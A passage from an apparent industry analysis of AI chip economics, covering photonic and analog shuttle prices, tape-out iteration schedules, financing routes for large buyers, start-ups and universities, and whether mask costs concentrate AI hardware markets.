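Photonic runs are also infrequent. Tower has four tape-ins for PH18M and two for PH18DA in 2026. Europractice's calendar lists three photonic runs in the year at GlobalFoundries and two at the Belgian research centre imec for its main photonic process, compared with eight for GlobalFoundries' 22nm logic.

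### Prices per block

Photonic shuttle space often comes in fixed blocks. The table uses Europractice's standard prices for 2026.

| Process | Area | Price | Price per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries 45nm photonics | 25 mm² | €242,000 | €9,680 |
| imec iSiPP50G photonics | 26.5 mm² | €44,000 | €1,659 |
| imec photonics, passive devices only | 26.5 mm² | €12,800 | €483 |
| GlobalFoundries 12nm logic | 25 mm² | €687,500 | €27,500 |

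GlobalFoundries charges more than five times as much as imec for a similar area, but its process puts transistors on the same die as the photonic devices. An imec customer needs a separate electronic chip. A 5 mm² chip made in GlobalFoundries' 28nm process would add about €62,000, and the two chips would then have to be joined. The imec price includes only 25 dies, which isn't many if some break during packaging.

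Every photonic process in the table is cheap per square millimetre compared with 12nm logic, but photonic devices are so large that very few fit in that area. PACE 2, a photonic AI chip from the Shanghai company Lightelligence, multiplies by a 128 by 128 matrix of weights and covers 600 mm², or about 0.037 mm² per weight. At the same density, a 25 mm² block would hold a matrix of only 26 by 26.

A digital circuit that multiplies two 8-bit numbers and adds the result to a total takes perhaps 3,000 transistors, or about 0.0001 mm² at 12nm, which would cost about €3 on the shuttle. The area for one photonic weight would cost about €350 at GlobalFoundries' 45nm price, or €60 at imec's. The photonic PACE 2 also runs slower than OpenAI's digital Jalapeño, at 1 GHz compared with 1.7 GHz, so speed doesn't make up the difference.

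Two blocks on a GlobalFoundries shuttle cost €484,000, and SemiAnalysis estimates that an ordinary 45nm mask set costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. A company may therefore do better to buy its own masks once a photonic chip exceeds about 50 mm², compared with around 145 mm² for 12nm logic.

Analog memory can be a much cheaper addition. The German research institute IHP charges €7,300 per mm² for its 130nm SG13G2 process, and its memristor option adds €2,500 plus €600 per mm². A 5 mm² chip costs €36,500 without memristors and €42,000 with them, an increase of 15%. IHP's listed prices are for teaching and publicly funded research, so a company developing a product may pay more. IHP offers memristors on only two runs in 2026, compared with eight runs for TSMC's 22nm process, which can include a similar kind of memory.

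### Three attempts side by side

The next table compares a photonic chip on Tower's PH18M process with a digital chip on TSMC's 16nm shuttle, which takes 88 days from tape-out to shipment. Each team needs three attempts and spends at least four months after each delivery on testing and redesign. The 2027 runs are assumed to fall on about the same dates as in 2026.

| | Photonic chip | Digital chip |
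|---|---|---|
| First design submitted | 28 October 2025 | 7 April 2026 |
| First dies | 22 June 2026 | 4 July 2026 |
| Second design submitted | 27 October 2026 | 30 November 2026 |
| Second dies | 21 June 2027 | Late February 2027 |
| Third design submitted | Late October 2027 | August 2027 |
| Third dies | June 2028 | November 2027 |
| Total | 32 months | 19 months |

The photonic chip spends nearly three quarters of its 32 months in the factory, compared with less than half of 19 months for the digital chip, so a faster team helps the digital project more. If testing and redesign took two months instead of four, the digital project would finish in 15 months.

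The photonic team would gain much less. Even if it could correct the chip in seven weeks, it would finish only two or three months sooner, because its third design would just miss the May 2027 run and wait until August. The cheap masks help here, because with its own set the team could start each run as soon as the design was ready. It would then finish in about 27 months, if the factory took as long as it does for a shuttle.

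The shuttle fees are a small part of the cost. A team of ten engineers, at $13,000 a month each in pay and benefits, costs about $1.7 million over the 13 months that separate the two projects. Three GlobalFoundries photonic blocks cost €726,000.

Assuming three attempts for each chip probably favors the photonic one. If the digital team succeeded on its second attempt, it would finish after 11 months. But it would still have to buy a much more expensive mask set for its final product.

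### Lightelligence: photonic computing since 2017

Lightelligence's history is unusually well documented because the company published a prospectus before its shares began trading in Hong Kong in April 2026. Its founder, Shen Yichen, was first author of a 2017 paper in *Nature Photonics* on using light for deep learning. The table is based on *業務*, the business section of the draft prospectus.

| Date | Chip | Size of matrix | Result |
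|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | First prototype | Not given | Ran a model on a standard set of handwritten digits |
| December 2021 | PACE | 64 × 64 | Over 100 times faster than a comparable GPU on certain optimisation problems |
| March 2025 | PACE 2 | 128 × 128 | Can run Llama 2 and an image-recognition model |
| In development | PACE 3 | 256 × 256 | Meant for generating text with language models |

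The gap between the company's chips grew from 32 months to 39, although the company describes its product cycle as getting faster. PACE 2 was a much bigger step, with over 40,000 photonic devices compared with about 16,000 in PACE. The gaps are measured between finished products, each of which may have taken several tape-outs.

PACE's speed advantage applies to a narrow class of problems. Its energy efficiency is less impressive, at 2.38 trillion operations per second per watt, including the laser. Nvidia's published peak figures work out to about 1.6 for the A100 of 2020 and 2.8 for the H100 of 2022. PACE was therefore more efficient than the A100, which was on sale when PACE was being designed in 2021, but less efficient than the H100 released a year later. GPUs rarely reach their peak ratings in practice, so this comparison favours them.

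Meanwhile, Lightelligence focused more on optical interconnects, which carry data between chips, because customers wanted them sooner. More than half of its patents apply to both businesses. Its revenue rose from 38 million yuan in 2023 to 106 million (about $15 million) in 2025. It lost 1.34 billion yuan that year, according to Caixin Global's *Optical Interconnect Maker Lightelligence Files for Hong Kong IPO* (2026), though losses before a Hong Kong listing often include accounting charges on investors' shares as well as actual spending.

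Photonic computing is still a tiny business. Lightelligence's prospectus cites an estimate by the consultancy Frost & Sullivan that the Chinese market was worth 63.7 million yuan (about $9 million) in 2025, less than the price of one 7nm mask set. According to etnet, a Hong Kong financial site, the company counts PACE and PACE 2 as commercialised. Yet *概要*, the summary of the draft prospectus, says that the company applied under special rules for technology companies whose revenue is too low for the exchange to treat them as commercial.

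The company's shares still rose 384% on their first day of trading, and the offering raised about $293.5 million after costs, according to Yicai Global's *China's Xizhi Tech Pops in Hong Kong Trading Debut*, which uses the company's Chinese name. The company plans to spend 70% of the proceeds on research and development over five years, or about $41 million a year for interconnects and computing together. That could pay for many photonic prototypes but only one or two 3nm mask sets a year.

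### Mythic: analog computing in flash memory

Mythic, an American company founded in 2012, makes chips that store weights in flash cells and multiply by passing current through them. It announced its first product, the M1108, in 2020 and a smaller version, the M1076, in 2021. Both used a 40nm process. By then it had raised about $165 million, far more than 40nm masks would cost. It ran out of money in late 2022, survived by raising $13 million in 2023, and raised another $125 million in December 2025.

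Mythic had working chips two years before it nearly failed. Its main difficulty was turning them into something customers could use. Taner Ozcelik, who took over as chief executive about two years ago, says in *Mythic and Videantis* (Harold, 2026) that matrix multiplication is 95% of the problem and that the analog chip can't do the other 5%. Mythic has teamed up with Videantis, a German designer of digital processors, to handle the rest.

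That last 5% matters a great deal. Suppose the 95% refers to energy use, and that the analog part uses a hundredth of the energy a GPU would need. If the remaining 5% ran no more efficiently than on a GPU, the overall improvement would be

1 ÷ (0.95 ÷ 100 + 0.05) ≈ 17 times

Even a perfect analog multiplier could improve efficiency at most 20 times. To reach the hundredfold saving over GPUs that the two companies discuss, the digital part would also have to be about a hundred times more efficient, or the analog part would have to handle more of the computation. Ozcelik's case for a very efficient digital partner is sound, but the hundredfold saving is still a goal.

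Mythic has also invested heavily in software under Ozcelik. Its website, *Accelerate AI Innovation Today*, advertises real-world deployments and lists four products, including the M1. The company has survived and has money to spend, but after 14 years it is still building a complete product around its multiplier.

### From a working prototype to production

A laboratory prototype can use a laser on a bench that an engineer adjusts, but a product needs the laser, or a fibre leading to it, fixed in place for years. In the PACE series, an array of fibres brings in light from an external laser. The photonic chip also needs a custom electronic chip, joined to it by thousands of tiny metal bumps. Its maker must therefore design at least two chips, and a respin of either can delay the product.

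On an analog chip, the converters can use much of the energy that the memory cells save. Krestinskaya and colleagues assume only one output converter for each grid of cells, because converters already take up a substantial share of the hardware. In a grid with 128 columns, the converter has to read them one at a time, which loses some of the speed gained by calculating them all at once. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* warns that converters, calibration and imperfect devices can together cancel out the whole system's energy savings.

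Calibration also has to work on every unit sold. A team can spend a day calibrating one prototype, but at that rate 10,000 chips would take 27 years on a single test station. So the product has to calibrate itself, and keep doing so as it heats up and ages.

Some customers, such as carmakers, require chips to meet safety standards. Videantis's digital design is in a rear-view camera used in more than 30 million cars, and Videantis and the supplier Continental took two years to get that camera ready. An analog chip for cars would have to meet similar standards even though the values stored in its cells can drift.

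Finally, the maker needs a foundry process that gives consistent results in volume. Lightelligence says it worked with several Chinese foundries to develop design kits for its optical-link chips, partly to improve yield. It also wrote its own simulation software. Designers of digital chips can get design kits and simulation software ready-made.

The boom in optical links has made photonic foundries much busier. Tower's photonics revenue more than doubled to $228 million in 2025, and its customers include Innolight and Marvell, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tower Semiconductor revives shuttered Panasonic-era fab in $3 billion Japan photonics expansion*. For 2027, its largest customers have signed contracts worth $1.3 billion and paid $290 million in advance to reserve capacity (Tower Semiconductor, 2026). A start-up benefits from a process these customers have helped pay for, but it has to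 compete with them for wafers.

A process good enough for optical links may not be good enough for photonic computing. Lightelligence says PACE 2 has about 1,000 times as many photonic devices as a typical link chip. If one device in 10,000 failed at random, 99.6% of chips with 40 devices would be flawless, but fewer than 2% of chips with 40,000 would be. For half of the larger chips to be flawless, no more than about one device in 58,000 could fail. Otherwise the designers would have to add spare devices or work around the faulty ones.

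## How large buyers, start-ups and universities pay for a chip

Designers of both electronic and photonic chips need money years before the chips do useful work. The source of that money largely determines who loses it if the tape-out fails and who controls the chip if it works.

| Route | Who pays before tape-out | Who loses most if the chip fails | Who controls the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large buyer with its own chip | The buyer | The buyer | The buyer, with a design-service company |
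| AI company leasing another firm's custom chip | The chip's owner | The owner, while the AI company waits for computing power | The owner |
| Start-up | Investors | Investors, and staff who hold shares | Founders and investors, until a sale |
| University or small firm on a shuttle | A public funder, the university or the firm | The designer, who loses a small fee and some months | The designer, within the foundry's terms |

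### Companies that are their own customers

Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI don't have to find buyers for their chips. They know roughly how much computing their services will need, so they can estimate in advance whether a custom chip will pay for itself.

OpenAI wants to run 10 gigawatts of computing on its own chips by 2029, according to Axios. If each chip uses 2 kilowatts, including its share of the memory, networking and cooling, that would take five million chips, and a fixed cost of $500 million would add $100 to each. At a saving of $5,000 per chip, the first 100,000 chips, or 2% of the planned total, would repay that cost. OpenAI will probably need several generations of chips to reach 10 gigawatts, each with its own fixed cost, but five generations would add only $500 per chip.

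A buyer this large can afford a failed tape-out and can fall back on GPUs, as Meta did in 2022. OpenAI still relies on Nvidia, especially for training. The delay probably costs more than the failed tape-out itself, because the buyer has to keep paying Nvidia's prices in the meantime.

Google and Amazon can also rent their chips to others. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has committed to pay at least $121.3 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon whether or not it uses the capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The money becomes due only as Google and Amazon deliver the capacity. Not all of it will pay for custom chips, since both companies also rent out Nvidia GPUs. But if a tenth of Google's share paid for its own chips, that would be $12 billion, 24 times a $500 million fixed cost.

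### What design-service companies supply and charge

Google owns the design and software of its TPUs. Broadcom turns the design into a layout that TSMC can manufacture, and supplies packaging, power management and the high-speed circuits that carry data between chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom expands Anthropic deal to 3.5GW of Google TPU capacity from 2027*. OpenAI divides the work with Broadcom in a similar way. *OpenAI and Broadcom's AI chip has a name* (Nusca, 2026) notes that the other large buyers also use experienced partners.

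These partners earn far more from finished chips than from NRE fees. NRE and licensed blocks made up 13% of Global Unichip's sales in January 2026 (GUC, 2026) and 14% over the first quarter (Quartr, *Global Unichip (3443) Q1 2026 earnings summary*, 2026).

But design work seems to earn more profit per dollar of sales than production. Alchip, another Taiwanese design-service company, shipped few chips in late 2025, and its gross margin rose to 42% because more of its sales were NRE, according to Quartr's *Alchip Technologies (3661) Q4 2025 earnings summary* (2026). GUC's gross margin was 27.2% in the first quarter of 2026, but the figures in Quartr's *Global Unichip Q3 2026 earnings summary* imply that it fell to about 21% in the third, when production led the company's growth. Its gross profit still rose from NT$3.1 billion to NT$3.9 billion because it sold much more.

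A design-service company therefore has good reason to accept a low NRE fee if it expects large orders to follow. It then shares the customer's risk, because a cancelled or unsuccessful chip brings no production revenue.

A supplier like Alchip can also lose a customer between chip generations. Alchip's revenue fell 39% in 2025, to $992 million, after it failed to win orders from a major customer, according to the Taipei Times. Its largest customer's share of revenue fell from 60% to 18%, or from roughly $980 million to $180 million. Alchip has since won the customer back and planned to start ramping up production of a 3nm accelerator for it in June 2026. The customer, apparently Amazon, also bought about $75 million of new Alchip shares.

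Buyers can switch partners because each generation needs a new layout anyway, and they have a growing choice of firms. MediaTek, best known for smartphone chips, has reportedly won a contract to help design a Google TPU. It plans to start making its first AI chip of this kind in the last three months of 2026, according to S&P Global (2026). Analysts make the bold forecast that its revenue from such chips will grow from about $2.2 billion in 2026 to $45 billion in 2028.

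### The contract terms that companies disclose

Companies rarely publish the one-time engineering (NRE) fee or the price per chip, but their filings disclose other terms. Broadcom's *Form 8-K* (2026) announces a long-term agreement to develop and supply future generations of Google's TPUs. A separate agreement covers networking and other parts for Google's AI racks until as late as 2031. The filing does not state a minimum order.

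Marvell has given Google a warrant, a right to buy shares at a fixed price. It covers 58.97 million shares at $206.58 each, or $12.2 billion in total, according to Verdict. Google earns a small part of the warrant during the first year and the rest in 240 equal steps, one for every $500 million of custom products it buys, according to Marvell's filing.

The warrant works like a rebate whose size depends on Marvell's share price. Each $500 million purchase gives Google the right to buy about 240,000 shares at a fixed price. That right is worth $24 million, or 4.8% of the purchase, if the shares trade $100 above the fixed price, and nothing for the time being if they trade below it.

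To earn every share in the warrant, Google would have to spend $120 billion with Marvell by the end of Marvell's fiscal 2033, or about $18 billion a year. Marvell's total revenue in fiscal 2026 was $8.2 billion, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The warrant gives Google a reason to buy more but doesn't require it to, so Marvell can't count on the $120 billion.

Marvell's own suppliers don't give it the same freedom. *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in a Marvell filing, lists at least $458.2 million in agreed purchases of wafers, substrates and other manufacturing products through fiscal 2033. Marvell has to honour those agreements even if customers order less than expected. A company of its size can bear that risk, but a start-up would find it much harder to offer suppliers the same guarantee.

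Some agreements cover several generations of chips. Marvell (2024) announced a five-year deal with Amazon that covers custom AI products and several kinds of networking chip. The deal also includes Marvell's use of Amazon's cloud. A deal like this gives the design-service company more reason to invest in reusable circuits, because it is more likely to use them again.

### Anthropic leases chips and plans its own

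An AI company can use custom chips without paying for their design up front, as Anthropic does. In April 2026, Anthropic agreed to use several gigawatts of new TPU capacity from 2027 (Anthropic, 2026). Broadcom puts its part of this at about 3.5 gigawatts and says the amount used depends on Anthropic's continued commercial success.

The arrangement has since become a five-year lease worth $125.2 billion, and Broadcom has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion towards it, according to KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. The loan would be in notes that can convert into Anthropic shares. Interest is 9% and is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash, according to Rijo's (2026) *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. If Anthropic borrowed the full amount at once and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about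 $65 billion.

Broadcom thus takes on much of Anthropic's risk and could lose both chip sales and the money it lent if Anthropic's business shrinks. The loan is large even for Broadcom, which expects about $115 billion of AI chip revenue in fiscal 2027. Broadcom has some protection, because Anthropic has put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit, and certain defaults would make much of the lease due immediately.

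Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Broadcom's double role as supplier and lender creates potential conflicts of interest. Forlini (2026) explains in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Google and Amazon have conflicts too, because they invest in Anthropic, sell it computing and compete with it, and they could put their own needs first when capacity is short. Anthropic has spent years on software that distributes its work among TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and GPUs, which makes it less dependent on any one supplier.

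Anthropic has also started work on a chip of its own. Reports in April 2026 said it was in the early stages of exploring the idea and had no dedicated team. In *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip*, Liu later reported early-stage work and discussions with Samsung as a possible manufacturer. Anthropic confirmed its plans in August and said it was hiring engineers, according to The Standard's *Anthropic to build in-house chip design team for Claude, hire engineers*. It intends to design the chip together with future models. An ordinary accelerator may have slightly more or less memory than a given model needs, and joint design can remove that mismatch, according to SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026).

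By November, Anthropic's chip team had 15 people, who were using Claude for engineering and design tasks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discusses Claude's Role in Its Custom Chip Engineering*. The engineers reportedly think Claude could make them faster than Nvidia or AMD, but they were comparing their own estimate with guesses about how those companies work. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic is using Claude to design its own AI chips* (2026) says Anthropic hasn't disclosed how far along the design is or when production will start. The team is small for a large accelerator, so Anthropic will probably need a design-service company for the layout.

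Anthropic can easily afford the fixed cost of a custom AI chip. daily.dev's *Anthropic is exploring building its own AI chips* puts that cost at roughly $500 million. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026, or roughly $500 million every eight days. The Next Web (2026) makes a similar point about the company's scale.

The savings are less certain. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276 billion for the capacity they deliver, even if its own chip is cheaper, so the chip can save money only on computing beyond those commitments. A team that started in August 2026 would deploy its chip in early 2029 if it kept to the schedule of OpenAI, which needed about two and a half years from hiring its first chip team to its planned first deployment.

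### How start-ups raise money around a tape-out

A start-up has no large computing bill to reduce, so investors have to pay for the chip before anyone buys it. They usually pay in stages, and the company has to prove something at each stage to get the next payment.

Suppose a start-up needs $10 million for an FPGA prototype and a test chip, then $60 million for a complete 7nm chip, and finally $200 million for production. It has a 40% chance of passing the first stage and a 50% chance of passing the second. Investors who pay in stages can expect to spend

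$10 million + 0.4 × $60 million + 0.4 × 0.5 × $200 million = $74 million

The start-up has a one in five chance of reaching production no matter how it raises the money. But investors who committed all $270 million at the start would risk much more on a company that will probably fail.

If a start-up's founders raise all the money early, investors demand a large part of the company because there is no working chip yet. Founders who wait until the chip works can sell shares at a higher price, but they may run out of money first.

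A respin makes this problem worse, because the company needs more money just when it has a faulty chip to show. With 100 engineers at $13,000 a month each, a six-month delay costs $7.8 million, and a new 7nm mask set costs another $10 million. The start-up in the example should therefore raise nearly $80 million for the second stage instead of $60 million, or accept the risk that a metal-only change won't be enough.

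Production needs the most money. Making 10,000 accelerators at $5,000 each ties up $50 million before the first customer pays, and a supplier may want a deposit. At this stage, a large advance order from a customer helps more than another good benchmark result.

### Etched, Cerebras and Tenstorrent

Etched, a Californian company founded in 2022, designs Sohu, an accelerator that runs only transformers. It raised $120 million in June 2024 and had reportedly raised $800 million in total by July 2026. SemiAnalysis estimates that a 7nm chip costs a start-up $50–75 million, so $800 million would pay for more than ten such projects. Sohu costs more per attempt because it uses a more advanced process and high-bandwidth memory, but Etched should still be able to afford a respin and its first production orders.

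In 2024 Etched announced that unnamed customers had reserved tens of millions of dollars' worth of hardware. Investors have since put many times that amount into the company, so they carry nearly all the risk that its Sohu chip works but sells poorly, or that AI companies move away from transformers.

Cerebras unveiled its first chip in 2019, about four years after its founding, and its third in 2024. Each chip fills almost a whole wafer. The foundry prints the same pattern repeatedly across the wafer and connects the copies, so the chip doesn't need a separate mask set for each part.

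Even a start-up with three generations of working chips may depend on the budget of a single large buyer. Cerebras got 83% of its revenue in 2023 and 87% in the first half of 2024 from the Abu Dhabi company G42. In January 2026 OpenAI agreed to buy computing from Cerebras in a deal reportedly worth more than $10 billion, and OpenAI now uses Cerebras chips for inference.

Tenstorrent, founded in Toronto in 2016, started more cheaply by making its early accelerators on a 12nm process and moving to 6nm only later. It also earns money without manufacturing chips by licensing its processor designs to other chipmakers. In December 2024 it raised about $700 million, and it had by then reportedly signed customer contracts worth nearly $150 million. By June 2026, Qualcomm was in talks to buy the company for more than $10 billion, according to reports that Nusca cites.

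### What a sale means

When a large company buys a chip start-up, the price relative to the money invested gives some idea of whether the start-up succeeded.

Graphcore, a British designer of AI processors, had raised about $700 million and reached a valuation of $2.8 billion in 2020. Its chips worked, including one on a 7nm process, but its revenue in 2022 was only $2.7 million. SoftBank bought it in 2024, reportedly for around $600 million.

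In a sale like this, investors often have the right to be repaid before anyone else. If all of Graphcore's investors had that right, they would have received the whole $600 million and lost about 14% of what they put in, while employees with ordinary shares would have received nothing. Still, Graphcore kept its engineers and gained a wealthy owner.

Groq did much better. Its founder, Jonathan Ross, had worked on Google's first TPU. Groq's chips became known for producing text quickly, and in September 2025 investors valued the company at $6.9 billion. Three months later Nvidia agreed to license its technology for a reported $20 billion. Ross and other senior staff moved to Nvidia, while Groq stayed independent and kept running its cloud service.

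The licence was non-exclusive, so Groq can still offer the same technology to others, but most of the people who knew how to develop it further went to Nvidia. Groq's investors made large profits, but customers who wanted it to keep competing with Nvidia had reason to be disappointed.

AMD's purchase of Taalas was also a success for investors. Even excluding payments that depend on later conditions, AMD paid about seven times what Taalas had raised. AMD also took over the cost of making future chips, which a 25-person company would have struggled to finance alone.

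Nusca reports that Qualcomm agreed to pay about $3.9 billion for Modular, whose software runs AI models on processors from different makers. A start-up whose chip sells badly may therefore still have valuable software if it works on other hardware.

### Discounts and open design kits

Universities usually want a chip that tests an idea or teaches students, so they can take risks a company would avoid. A failed tape-out may delay a student by a year but rarely threatens the university.

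The academic discount on a shuttle is fairly small. Europractice charges academic customers 20% less than its standard price for 1 mm² on TSMC's 28nm process and 13% less at 16nm. A university saves more from being able to buy such a small block than from the discount.

Open process design kits also help universities. A design kit contains the foundry's layout rules, models of its transistors and a library of ready-made gates. Foundries normally keep it confidential, so a student can't publish a complete layout, and a university needs a legal agreement before anyone starts work. In 2020 Google and the foundry SkyWater published a kit for a 130nm process that anyone can download. GlobalFoundries later published an open kit for a 180nm process, and the research institute IHP did the same for its 130nm processes.

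IHP also charges less for designs the customer agrees to make open. On its shared open-source runs, the SG13G2 process costs €2,800 per mm² for an open design and €5,840 for a closed one. A 2 mm² chip therefore costs €5,600 if the design is open and €11,680 if it is closed.

On a simpler IHP process, the price falls as more people take part. An open design costs €1,500 per mm² if the combined area of all the designs exceeds 100 mm², and €1,000 per mm² if it exceeds 150 mm². Europractice charges €913 per mm² for GlobalFoundries' open 180nm process, with a minimum charge for 6 mm², so the lowest possible price is nearly €5,500.

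### Tiny Tapeout and the end of Efabless

Tiny Tapeout, which started in 2022, makes chips affordable for hobbyists and school students. It puts hundreds of small digital circuits on one die, each in a tile of about 160 by 100 microns. Every participant can get the same chip on a circuit board and use a selector to switch on their own design or anyone else's.

A tile covers 0.016 mm², so at €1,500 per mm² the silicon costs €24. Most of the price pays for the board, the packaging and the organisers' work. One tile holds about a thousand gates, enough for a simple game or a tiny processor but far too few for a useful AI accelerator. If the shared selector fails, nobody's design works.

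The early Tiny Tapeout runs relied on Efabless, a Californian company that also organised free SkyWater runs paid for by Google. Companies and universities could buy 10 mm² of space and about 100 packaged chips from Efabless for roughly $10,000. Efabless shut down in March 2025 after failing to raise more money, while some customers' chips were still in production. Because these customers had paid in advance, they faced the risk of a small broker running out of money as well as the usual risk of faults in the chip.

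Several services have filled the gap. ChipFoundry took over the SkyWater runs and charged about $15,000 for a similar package. Another newcomer, wafer.space, uses GlobalFoundries' open 180nm process and offered 1,000 dies of about 20 mm² each for $7,000, or $7 per die. That quantity is enough for a small product as well as a test. Tiny Tapeout has moved some of its runs to IHP.

### Public programmes in four regions

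Governments support chip prototypes in different ways, and the node depends on whether they mainly want to train students or produce research.

| Region | Programme | Node | What designers get |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | NW AI Hub's shared run | 28nm | A place on a TSMC shuttle, awarded competitively |
| European Union | Europractice | 7nm and older | Lower prices and small blocks for universities |
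| South Korea | My Chip | 500nm | Free manufacturing for students |
| India | Chips to Startup | 180nm at the government's factory | Design tools and manufacturing for universities and start-ups |

South Korea's programme uses the oldest process, 500nm. As a rough estimate, assuming density scales with the inverse square of the node name, a 28nm process would fit about 300 times as many transistors into the same area. Students can still learn every step on a 500nm chip, from drawing the design to measuring real silicon. The American and European runs are better suited to AI research because their chips can hold enough memory and arithmetic units for a realistic test.

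India's programme aims to train 85,000 engineers over five years on a budget of about $30 million, or roughly $350 per engineer. By mid-2025 its students had received about 20 chips from the government's factory in Mohali. The programme was then giving many more people experience with design software than with finished chips.

### From a subsidised prototype to a product

These programmes produce at most a few dozen or a few hundred working dies, which is far from a product. An academic customer can buy 1 mm² on TSMC's 16nm shuttle for €26,592. Khazraee and colleagues put the fixed cost of a complete 16nm deep-learning chip at $8.6 million, more than 300 times as much. This slightly exaggerates the difference, because only the $8.6 million includes salaries.

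Most of the increase comes from the $5.7 million mask set, but a university spin-off also has to pay commercial rates for design software that its founders used cheaply as students. At $20,000 a month for each layout engineer, licences for five engineers would cost $1.2 million a year. The spin-off may also have to replace blocks that were licensed only for research.

The gap is much smaller on old processes. Jones estimates that a 90nm mask set costs $165,000, and a 130nm set should cost about the same or less. A $500,000 grant could pay for the masks, a respin and some wafers for a simple sensor chip with a small neural network. The same grant would cover less than 5% of one mask set for a 7nm accelerator.

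Some start-ups hope to make chip design cheaper. Architect Labs has raised $24 million to build an AI system that would design and verify custom chips from only a description of a customer's workload (Dina, 2026, *Architect Labs raises $24M for AI custom chip design*). If the system works, it could greatly reduce labour costs, which are a large part of the budget for an advanced chip. Customers would still have to buy masks, and $24 million would pay for only about one set at 3nm.

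## Do mask and iteration costs decide who competes in AI hardware?

When one mask set can use up a start-up's whole funding round, it is natural to suspect that chip costs keep AI hardware in a few hands. The argument runs as follows:

1. A competitive AI chip needs an advanced node.
2. A chip on an advanced node has a high fixed cost.
3. Only a large number of chips can repay that cost.
4. A failed attempt ruins a small company but not a large one.
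5. Therefore a few rich companies dominate AI hardware.

The first four statements are all partly true. A few companies do dominate, but mostly for other reasons.

### Does a competitive chip need an advanced node?

Advanced nodes bring in most of the money. In the third quarter of 2026, TSMC earned 79% of its wafer revenue at 7nm and below, and 33% at 3nm alone, according to *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대* (박, 2026). Some of this revenue comes from phone chips.

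Memory often limits a language model more than arithmetic does. Peng and colleagues note that the best systems use about 50% of a GPU's arithmetic capacity, or 40% of a TPU's, while generating text. With few requests at a time, utilization can fall to 1%. A finer node mainly adds arithmetic capacity that a chip limited by memory can't use.

Electricity is also a small expense. In the same paper, the purchase price is 97.7% of the total cost of an A100 bought at retail, and running it is the other 2.3%. A custom chip on an older node could use twice as much power for the same work and still be cheaper overall if it cost at least 3% less to buy.

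But this assumes that the owner can get as much electricity as it wants. DIGITIMES's *2027年全球AI伺服器出貨將達465萬台 Google TPU伺服器佔比將破4成 超越NVIDIA* (2026) reports that power shortages have left North American data centres with a huge backlog of unfinished projects. At a site with a fixed power supply, a chip that uses twice the energy per token halves the number of tokens the site can sell. Large data centres therefore almost need an advanced node, but most edge devices do not.

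### Fixed costs, volumes and failed attempts

The fixed cost of an advanced chip is high, but for a big order the wafers cost far more than the masks. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly raise quotes on advanced process nodes* lists rumoured prices of $18,000–20,000 for a 3nm wafer and $30,000 for a 2nm one. Even if every die worked, a million dies of 815 mm² would take about 15,900 wafers, which would cost $317 million at $20,000 per wafer.

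According to the same article, TSMC planned to charge 10% more for large AI processors in 2026. That increase would cost this customer about $32 million, slightly more than a 3nm mask set.

A custom chip also needs large volumes, from several thousand units to hundreds of thousands, so a company must have enough demand to fill them. Even a firm with $1 billion in the bank can't recover the cost if it has little computing to do. One with a huge computing bill may find suppliers willing to finance it, as Anthropic did. A start-up can also combine the demand of many small customers by selling them all the same chip, which is how Nvidia grew.

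The evidence that failed attempts to make a chip ruin small companies is weaker than it seems. Graphcore and Mythic both had working chips when they got into trouble. But start-ups that never produce a working chip get less attention, so the well-known cases probably understate the danger, even if test chips and staged funding reduce it.

### How concentrated the markets are

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the companies' market shares in percent:

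index = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

A monopoly scores 10,000. The US merger guidelines of 2023 call a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

Figures for four markets allow a rough comparison. *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) gives TrendForce's estimate for contract chipmaking. *Nvidia dominates AI robot chips with 69% market share* (Liao, 2026) covers the computing chips in robots. For China, *1‑Quarter Shift* (AdValorem, 2026), on an investor's website, repeats figures that Reuters took from the research firm IDC. DIGITIMES has a forecast for AI servers worldwide. The index is a minimum in each case because the sources give only the largest shares.

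| Market | Largest shares | Index, at least | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract chipmaking, second quarter of 2026 | TSMC 72.5% | 5,256 | Focus Taiwan |
| AI chips for robots, 2026 | Nvidia 69%, Intel 11%, Qualcomm 5%, AMD 2% | 4,911 | Liao |
| Data-centre AI chips in China, first half of 2026 | Nvidia 34%, Huawei 28% | 1,940 | AdValorem |
| AI servers worldwide, 2027 forecast | Google TPUs over 40% | 1,600 | DIGITIMES |

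The table doesn't fit the idea that mask costs decide who competes, which would predict the fewest competitors in the markets with the most expensive chips. Nvidia has 69% of the robot chip market, even though robot chips generally need less silicon than data-centre accelerators, and Liao names Nvidia's software as the critical factor. In data centres, where a chip can cost $500 million to develop, DIGITIMES expects Google to overtake Nvidia.

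That forecast counts servers, which differ in price and in the number of chips they hold, so Nvidia could still earn more. Analysts also disagree about the trend. In June, *ASICs are coming for Nvidia's GPU dominance* (Chen, 2026) suggested that custom chips could challenge Nvidia as early as 2027. A week later, *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition* (Chen, 2026) described Nvidia's dominance as spreading from training to inference.

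Manufacturing is the most concentrated market. A 2nm factory costs about $28 billion, over 900 times as much as a $30 million mask set. If fixed costs have given one company control of AI hardware, that company is TSMC, because of the cost of factories rather than mask sets.

### What else keeps companies out

| Barrier | Scale | Can money remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Masks | $20–30 million at 3nm | Yes |
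| Software | $314 million in IBS's estimate for a 2nm chip | Partly, over several years |
| High-bandwidth memory | Three main suppliers | Only if the company orders early |
| Packaging and substrates | Growing shortage of substrates | Only if the company orders early |
| Wafers | One dominant supplier | Usually, with large commitments |
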